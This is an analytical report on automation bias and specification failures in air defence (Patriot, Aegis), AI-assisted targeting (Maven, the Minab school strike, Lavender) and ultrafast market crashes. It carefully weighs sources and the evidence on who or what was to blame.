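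Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, not to engage aircraft. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot automatically identifies a track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to the friend-or-foe signal. A crew that accepts the label has little reason to consider that the track might be an aircraft.

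The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe equipment, which should have caught such mistakes, "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Other radars might also have helped, but the links between Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's ships were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

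The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, though public accounts leave some doubt about how much of that decision was left to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley emphasises automatic mode more, and clearly states that the F/A-18 shooting happened in that mode.

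After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before anything fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, a launcher returned to ready could fire without a further order. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

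An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of judging in hindsight. He pointed out that once an engagement began in automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence it. They could stop the process, but they could not easily question one step and let the rest continue.

Patriot crews had also learned not to question the system. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators were not taught this in training. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system, inexperienced people in key posts, and training that the Army's investigators criticised as "rote drills". Those investigators concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it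 told crews not to use automatic mode. Confidence in the system grew after the 1991 war, despite the failure at Dhahran and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

Both shootings involved fixed rules. The misclassifications point to a specification failure, since the rules for recognising missiles also matched other objects, and operators then missed the errors because of automation bias. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also blamed a largely automatic way of operating and recommended giving operators more control. Its members admitted that they often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

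### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a friendly-fire rate of 18%. The figure is accurate, but the sample is so small that one accident fewer would have made it 10%. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000. Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths.

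These numbers allow a more realistic version of the earlier false-alarm calculation. Suppose the computer flags all nine missiles and also, by mistake, 0.1% of the 41,000 sorties. The 0.1% is an illustration and not a measured rate. It gives 41 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18%.

This figure matches the friendly-fire rate only by coincidence. The 18% here is the share of alarms that are right, whereas the friendly-fire rate is the share of engagements that were wrong. An alarm would be more likely to be right than wrong only if the computer mislabelled fewer than about one sortie in 4,600.

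If the enemy launches 900 missiles and nothing else changes, there are still 41 false alarms, but about 96% of all alarms are real, and a crew that fires at every one will seldom be wrong. The Defense Science Board noted that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic system with operators who trusted it. In Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile, so firing at every alarm was far more dangerous.

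The calculation is crude because it counts only one chance of error per sortie. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and several might see the same aircraft, so the task force estimated that there could have been millions of sightings. Errors can also cluster, as when a broken friend-or-foe transmitter makes the same aircraft look suspicious to every battery it passes. A better classifier would help, as would giving it fewer friendly aircraft to judge, which is why the task force also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

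The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested it in a large exercise a few years later. Hawley, whose team helped to evaluate it, reports that simulated friendly fire was still far too common. The test crews were poorly prepared, so it is hard to know how much of this the software caused. The Army also tried a new battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, to replace the old arrangement in which two people in a van controlled the firing.

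### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Those cruisers carry Aegis, a combat system that does much the same job at sea as Patriot does on land. Kahn and colleagues compared the two because they are so similar. Crews of both can identify tracks by hand or let the computer do it, and Aegis has close equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. The services differ in what they tell their people to do.

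Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy leaned towards human judgement. Several trained sailors work to identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to check visually. Yet it also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, they must assume the contact was an enemy.

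Relying on people did not prevent the worst Aegis accident, in which the crew would have done better to trust the computer. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress and expecting an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

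Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can create automation bias or reduce it, and that neither service's approach removes the risk. The first point is convincing, because the services developed different habits with similar equipment. But a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. The services also faced different threats, and a cruiser has room for many more people than a van.

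### The cruiser Gettysburg in the Red Sea

A month after that study appeared, another Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for incoming cruise missiles.

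The Navy published a heavily redacted report a year later. The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organisational causes: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group, the ships did not work well together, and the crew did not push back hard enough against a mistaken decision. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also had not taken part in planning that night's strikes.

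Press accounts of the full report give equipment a larger role. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The friend-or-foe system had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The watch was also changing shifts, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar plane overhead was also faulty. The crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so two "unknown" contacts heading towards the ships looked like an attack.

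The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions listed in the same article. According to TWZ, the investigators listed the ship's deficient identification system among the circumstances of the shooting. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem also affected other ships and that engineers had worked to fix the software. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting faults in Aegis.

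None of these accounts reports that Aegis fired on its own. The captain decided to shoot, and investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged it wrong given the information he had, but accepted that some of the earlier decisions that limited his options were outside his control. He lost his command in January 2025.

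The finding closest to automation bias is that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. But the computer showed the jets as "unknown", and it was the crew who identified them as missiles. An accurate warning that the friend-or-foe system was down might have made the crew more doubtful.

The crew also had trouble stopping. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A faster order might have made no difference, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the crew had also targeted a third jet.

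### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the opening days of the war on Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the cause was under investigation.

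Within days, press reports pointed to a fighter jet rather than a ground battery like Patriot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the initial findings, that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people who also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Central Command would not comment. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported Congressional Research Service figures that list all three jets as friendly-fire losses.

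Some commentators linked the shootings to AI almost at once, as in New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). No published finding supports that link. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, investigators need to know what the pilot saw and what ground controllers had said. Friendly fire between aircraft can happen without an air-defence battery. After an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

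## AI-assisted targeting: the Minab strike and other contested cases

On the first day of the war, two days before the three jets went down over Kuwait, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American commanders were choosing targets that day with help from the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, but it is much less clear how far the software contributed. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what reporters know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

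### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in the 2010s as a Pentagon effort to help analysts search huge quantities of video. Google wrote the early software but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026). The system now uses much more than video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that it takes in more than 179 data feeds.

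*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), gives the fullest public description of how people use Maven. Military targeting software now combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Maven can use this material to suggest possible targets, then help staff rank them and work out how to hit each one, including the munitions and fuel required. Planners click and drag targets through these stages in a single program, so work that once took hours or days takes minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials confirmed the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

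Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the steps that American doctrine requires before a strike. The commander states the objectives, and staff then develop a list of targets, confirm that each is a lawful military target, and match weapons to them. A military lawyer reviews the list before the commander approves it. Analysts may also check the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. The lawyer works from the same file as the commander, so if the file wrongly describes a building as a barracks, the legal review will not reveal the error.

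Reports disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti wrote that it scans and summarises documents for Maven. Manson said that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing earlier reports, said that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A Defense Department programmer referred to a "Claude-based system" built into many decisions, but Defense One thought this misleading because Claude is only one part of Maven.

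Some of these accounts are compatible, since a model that only summarises documents could still raise the number of targets by helping staff finish each file sooner. But none of the accounts is based on published technical documents. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, complained that the government would not explain what its AI systems do in war. The figure of 5,000 also describes speed rather than Maven's measured accuracy.

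### The school and its database entry

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down watchtowers and opened three public entrances, according to Just Security. They also painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, notes that Reuters found years of photographs of pupils on the school's website and an entry for the school in a local business listing. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, still listed the building as part of the base.

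The New York Times reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Its sources were unnamed people who had heard the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. The newspaper also reported that the satellite images used for the target were seven years old.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected the entry. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an unnamed American official said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people who develop targets never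 learned of it. The two reports agree closely, though they may draw on the same official or draft findings.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised long-standing weaknesses in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Minab was probably not an isolated case, since some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

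The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites, which could have revealed the mistake. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that work on updating the lists stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the size of the office. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts went beyond that office. The department had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their posts, according to the law professor Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

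But the cuts cannot explain the original error, because the analyst's note went astray in 2019, about three years before Congress ordered the creation of the civilian protection office. Bryant said that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts removed a chance to find the mistake, but no published evidence shows that a fully staffed office would have checked the Minab entry in time.

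### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. local time. Teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One mother recalled that the school rang at 11:08. Her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck, and he and their daughter died. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile landing at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

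Airwars says at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it. Just Security says three did, and the Associated Press could not verify the number. Just Security also says the principal phoned parents and moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile, and asks whether commanders could have held back the rest. If the teacher's timing is right, commanders had almost no time to react. Several other witnesses also say the phone calls came before the first missile.

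The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, which suggests a planned strike on the whole base rather than one stray weapon. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is thought to have. Video that the investigative group Bellingcat located shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, with smoke already rising near the school.

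American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but the average does not show how long anyone spent checking Minab. The base was a fixed site, and Albergotti's sources thought it had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades. They said reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

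How carefully reviewers could check each target depended on how many reviewers there were, which is not public. If 20 reviewers had each worked 24 hours over two days and divided 1,000 targets equally, they would have had about 29 minutes per target. Five reviewers would have had about seven.

### How many people died

Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the highest widely reported figure, which appeared in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). A UN mission later reported a lower figure, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

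| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador, March | At least 175 | Mostly young children |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Later revised by the local prosecutor |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified, including 123 children |
| UN mission | 157 | |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 35 adults and a fetus |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Airwars searched for each name in independent sources, and the prosecutor used forensic identification. The prosecutor also had little political reason to reduce a figure that the government was using in its propaganda. Iran's footballers still wore "#168" badges when they arrived at the World Cup months later. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above them, though many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

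### Who or what was to blame

The detailed accounts agree that the target data was out of date but differ on whether Maven made the error more likely to lead to a strike.

Less than three weeks after the attack, Albergotti argued against blaming AI. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, most of them unnamed. They said the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners had chosen the Minab base in advance. They believed human analysts had overlooked public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Software that compares images pixel by pixel might have detected the new walls, but reviewers would have had to request the comparison, and the sources did not know whether anyone had.

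This account is plausible, and later reports about the analyst's note support much of it. But it mostly describes how the military normally chooses fixed targets, and the sources could not say exactly what happened with this one. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably not have made the mistake is also a guess. The school ended up on the target list even though the military had AI tools available.

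Crootof also blames people, but for a different reason. She thinks bad data in a target-selection system probably caused the strike, and accepts that AI can spread such errors faster and make users overconfident. But she argues that the Pentagon should bear the blame even if AI played a part, because it designed the decision process and scrapped measures meant to prevent such mistakes. Her article is about responsibility and does not show that Maven was uninvolved.

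In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that gave AI a larger role. Citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, it listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. According to EconoTimes, it also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some retellings exaggerated the finding. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) named only AI in its headline, although the article listed all four causes.

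Bloomberg's sources were involved in the review, so they were probably closer to the evidence than Albergotti's. But they were also anonymous, and "overreliance" could mean several things. Target reviewers might have approved Maven's recommendations without looking at the images, or commanders might have given analysts less time because they expected the software to do the work. Blaming software can also be convenient for an organisation that would otherwise have to blame its own officers.

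Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even if it is right, Maven could have contributed. If the software took the old entry from the database and recommended the building without showing how old the information was, it would have worked as designed while making an outdated record look like a fresh assessment. Just Security raises this possibility, writing that AI "may have laundered" the error into the strike plan. That would be a specification failure, because the design did not require a check on the age of the data. If reviewers then trusted the recommendation too readily, automation bias would have made the failure worse.

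The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but automation bias could still have influenced the decision. Outdated information can also lead to a mistaken strike without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they had relied on an old map.

The evidence for outdated data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for overreliance on AI. Several news organisations reported from their own sources that the data was outdated, and satellite images show that the building had changed. The claim of overreliance on AI depends mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed officials. The two explanations are also compatible. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come from false assumptions that nobody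 challenged. He warned that an AI system that copies the military's existing methods can make such errors happen faster.

There is also a legal dispute about intent. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security argued that a mistake based on old database entries would fall well short of the intent required for that charge under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It added that individual officers might still be guilty of neglecting their duties under American military law.

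### The missing Pentagon report

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission when he told Congress on 19 May that the Minab strike "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility, described the school as "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base", and said a fuller investigation was nearly complete. In late June, President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible.

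Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting checks.

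Investigators could probably settle most of the dispute using the military's records. The history of the database entry should show who reviewed the building after 2019 and which images they used. Maven's logs should show whether the software recommended the building or a planner took it from an existing list, and whether the screen displayed the date of the intelligence. If Claude summarised any documents about the site, investigators would need to see both the documents and the summaries.

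They would also need to know who opened the target's file, for how long, and whether anyone requested vetting or an image comparison. If reviewers studied the file for half an hour but had only old pictures, the outdated data would probably be the main cause. If they approved a Maven recommendation within seconds, automation bias would be a more likely explanation. Comparing their review times with those from before Maven would help show whether people had always approved fixed targets that quickly.

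### Earlier strikes involving Maven

In October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a van, killing two men and badly wounding a third. The survivor told the broadcaster NPR that all three were civilians, but the US military maintained that the van had appeared to be a threat.

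Maven reportedly detected the van. If it did, the detection was correct, and the dispute was over whether the people inside were dangerous. A system that recognises vehicles in video cannot determine that, and there is no public evidence that Maven was used to do so. The case is therefore weak evidence of an AI error, though it shows how a correct detection can lead to a disputed attack.

The US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for that month's strikes in the Middle East. Airwars recorded reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty. The admission does not show whether the software made a mistake.

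### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system known as Lavender reportedly identified people, not buildings or vehicles. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza.

According to the officers, Lavender was a machine-learning system that used information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to look for people with similar characteristics, such as belonging to the same chat groups or often changing phones. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

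The officers said the army approved widespread use of the system about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The error rate also depends on who counted as a militant. One source complained that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, Lavender was trained to flag the wrong people, which is a specification failure. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted some of the resulting mistakes as correct.

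One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But this check would miss every man Lavender had wrongly identified, such as a civilian using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The officers also said they had not been required to examine why Lavender had selected someone. Automation bias therefore only partly explains the brief checks, since the army's procedure would have allowed even an officer who distrusted Lavender to approve its targets quickly.

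The Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists but disputed the officers' account of what it did and how carefully people checked its output. The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews rest on anonymous testimony, and checking them would require the army's sample and its review logs.

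## What statistics, surveys and incident registers show

Nobody publishes a failure rate for AI in markets or in war, meaning the share of automated decisions that cause unintended harm. Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to observe, such as sudden price jumps, civilian deaths, firms' answers to questionnaires and news reports of accidents. None of these measures that share directly.

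### Price jumps too fast for people

The best-known count of price moves too quick for a person to react to comes from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), which searched US share price records from 2006 to 2011. A move counted if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. The paper found 18,520 such moves, at least a dozen per trading day across the market. Rises and falls were about equally common.

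The researchers blamed trading programs, mainly because of timing. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, as price movements usually do over longer periods. The pattern broke down when they included faster events. They inferred that people drop out of the market at these speeds, leaving the programs to trade with one another.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader watches the last few price movements and follows whichever of its strategies has done best lately. A very fast program has to be simple, so it uses only a few past movements, which limits the number of possible strategies. With three past movements, there are 16. If 1,000 programs share 16 strategies, about 60 of them on average use the same one, and they buy or sell together. Price swings in a crowded market like this grow in proportion to the number of traders, whereas in a diverse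 market they grow with its square root. A hundredfold increase in traders makes swings 100 times larger in a crowded market and ten times larger in a diverse one.

This would be an interaction effect, but the data did not show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues accepted that there were other possible explanations, and that choosing between them might require the identity of each trade.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes these crashes to American trading rules. It covers 5,140 mini flash crashes from the four months with the most, September to November 2008 and May 2010. The rules require traders to respect the best price on every exchange but do not protect the orders waiting behind it, so a trader using an intermarket sweep order can bypass them. Suppose two exchanges each show buy orders for 100 shares at $50. Behind these, exchange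 B has orders for thousands more at $49.99, while exchange A has only small orders scattered down to $49.50. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares quickly can send 100 to B and 900 to A. The price on A then falls 1% within milliseconds, while the better orders on B go unused.

About 68% of the events fitted this description. In one, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders. This sequence could happen without programs reacting to one another, and either a person or a program could have sent the order. The rule that Golub and colleagues blamed applies to buying as well as selling, so it would produce upward spikes as well as crashes. This answers Johnson and colleagues' earlier argument that a faulty rule about crashes could not be responsible, since upward spikes were just as common.

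The sweep-order explanation is better supported than the crowding model because it rests on labels attached to the trades. But it leaves more than a quarter of the events unclassified and doesn't explain why the exchange where the price fell had so few orders. Trading programs that had just cancelled their orders may have been part of the reason.

### What newer measurements add

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 492 of the 2021 events happened on one day, 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. They attribute that cluster to a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy shares back. Without that day, the 2021 average was about ten events per share, compared with about five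 in 2014.

These numbers show that sub-second jumps still occur and that their count depends strongly on market stress. The earlier data showed the same dependence, with October 2008 alone accounting for almost 16% of the events in six years. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and they cannot extend Johnson's count because it covered a different and larger set of shares.

Henrichs and colleagues blame thin liquidity for the events. The spread widened before a typical event, and the largest price jumps tended to follow relatively little trading. Events clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when traders cancel many orders. The researchers think it does not matter whether high-frequency firms, other programs or people cancel the orders. However, they inferred the cancellations because they did not have the full order book.

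Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off extreme price shocks, but found that they made the shocks worse by trading in the same direction. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* likewise concludes that these firms used up liquidity when it was scarce, even when the exchange was paying them to supply it, while slower traders bought at the reduced price. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority studied large UK shares from January 2014 to June 2015 and found that the firms driving the price were mostly hybrids, which trade mainly for clients but may use technology similar to that of high-frequency traders.

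This agrees with what investigators found about the 2010 Flash Crash, when fast traders added to the selling but did not start it. But Desagre and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on how researchers define an event. A method that looks for large price moves within fixed intervals identifies different events from one that follows each run of price changes.

None of these studies counts failures. Faulty programs cause some price jumps and impatient investors cause others, but the public record of trades looks the same in both cases. Most jumps are also too small and brief to do lasting damage.

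### How accurate Maven was

The most widely quoted statistic on military AI is a test result for Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The published figures give a single percentage, which does not separate missed targets from false identifications, the distinction that matters most for civilians. Software that finds 60 of the 100 military trucks in an area might also label five farm vehicles as military trucks, or 500. A missed truck is a lost opportunity for the attacker, but a mislabelled farm vehicle could lead to a wrongful strike.

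Manson's book on Project Maven puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the 30% figure to desert where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The Pentagon has greatly expanded Maven since then, so these early results are a poor guide to the version in use in 2026.

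There appears to be no newer public accuracy figure, and officials now talk about volume and speed. In testimony to Congress for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". An error rate of 1% would mean about 130 wrongful strikes, and 0.1% would mean about 13, but the testimony gives no evidence for either rate. The head of the agency that ran Maven had earlier claimed that a 20-person team using it outperformed the 2,000 people who did the same work in 2003. Airwars's account of that comparison also gives no error rate.

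### Somalia before and after Maven

Records of actual strikes offer one way around the missing test results. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used Airwars' records to compare American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition reached Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the same article, the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Bot Mutiny took the figures below from the analysis, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the others.

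| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a higher toll per strike.

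The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A single strike on a crowded building can also change the average number of deaths considerably.

American policy changed in the same period. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Shabibi accepts that these changes contributed.

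The timing suggests that they mattered a great deal. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) gives annual totals of US air strikes and raids from the research group New America: 13 in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 by October 2019. The steepest rise came in 2017, and Maven was present for only the last month of that year.

This comparison does not rule out an effect from Maven. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have helped keep the number of strikes rising after 2017, in which case it contributed to the deaths from those additional strikes. Alternatively, it may have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused others. The "before" period is also an awkward baseline because it includes nine months under the new rules. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not, but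 the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

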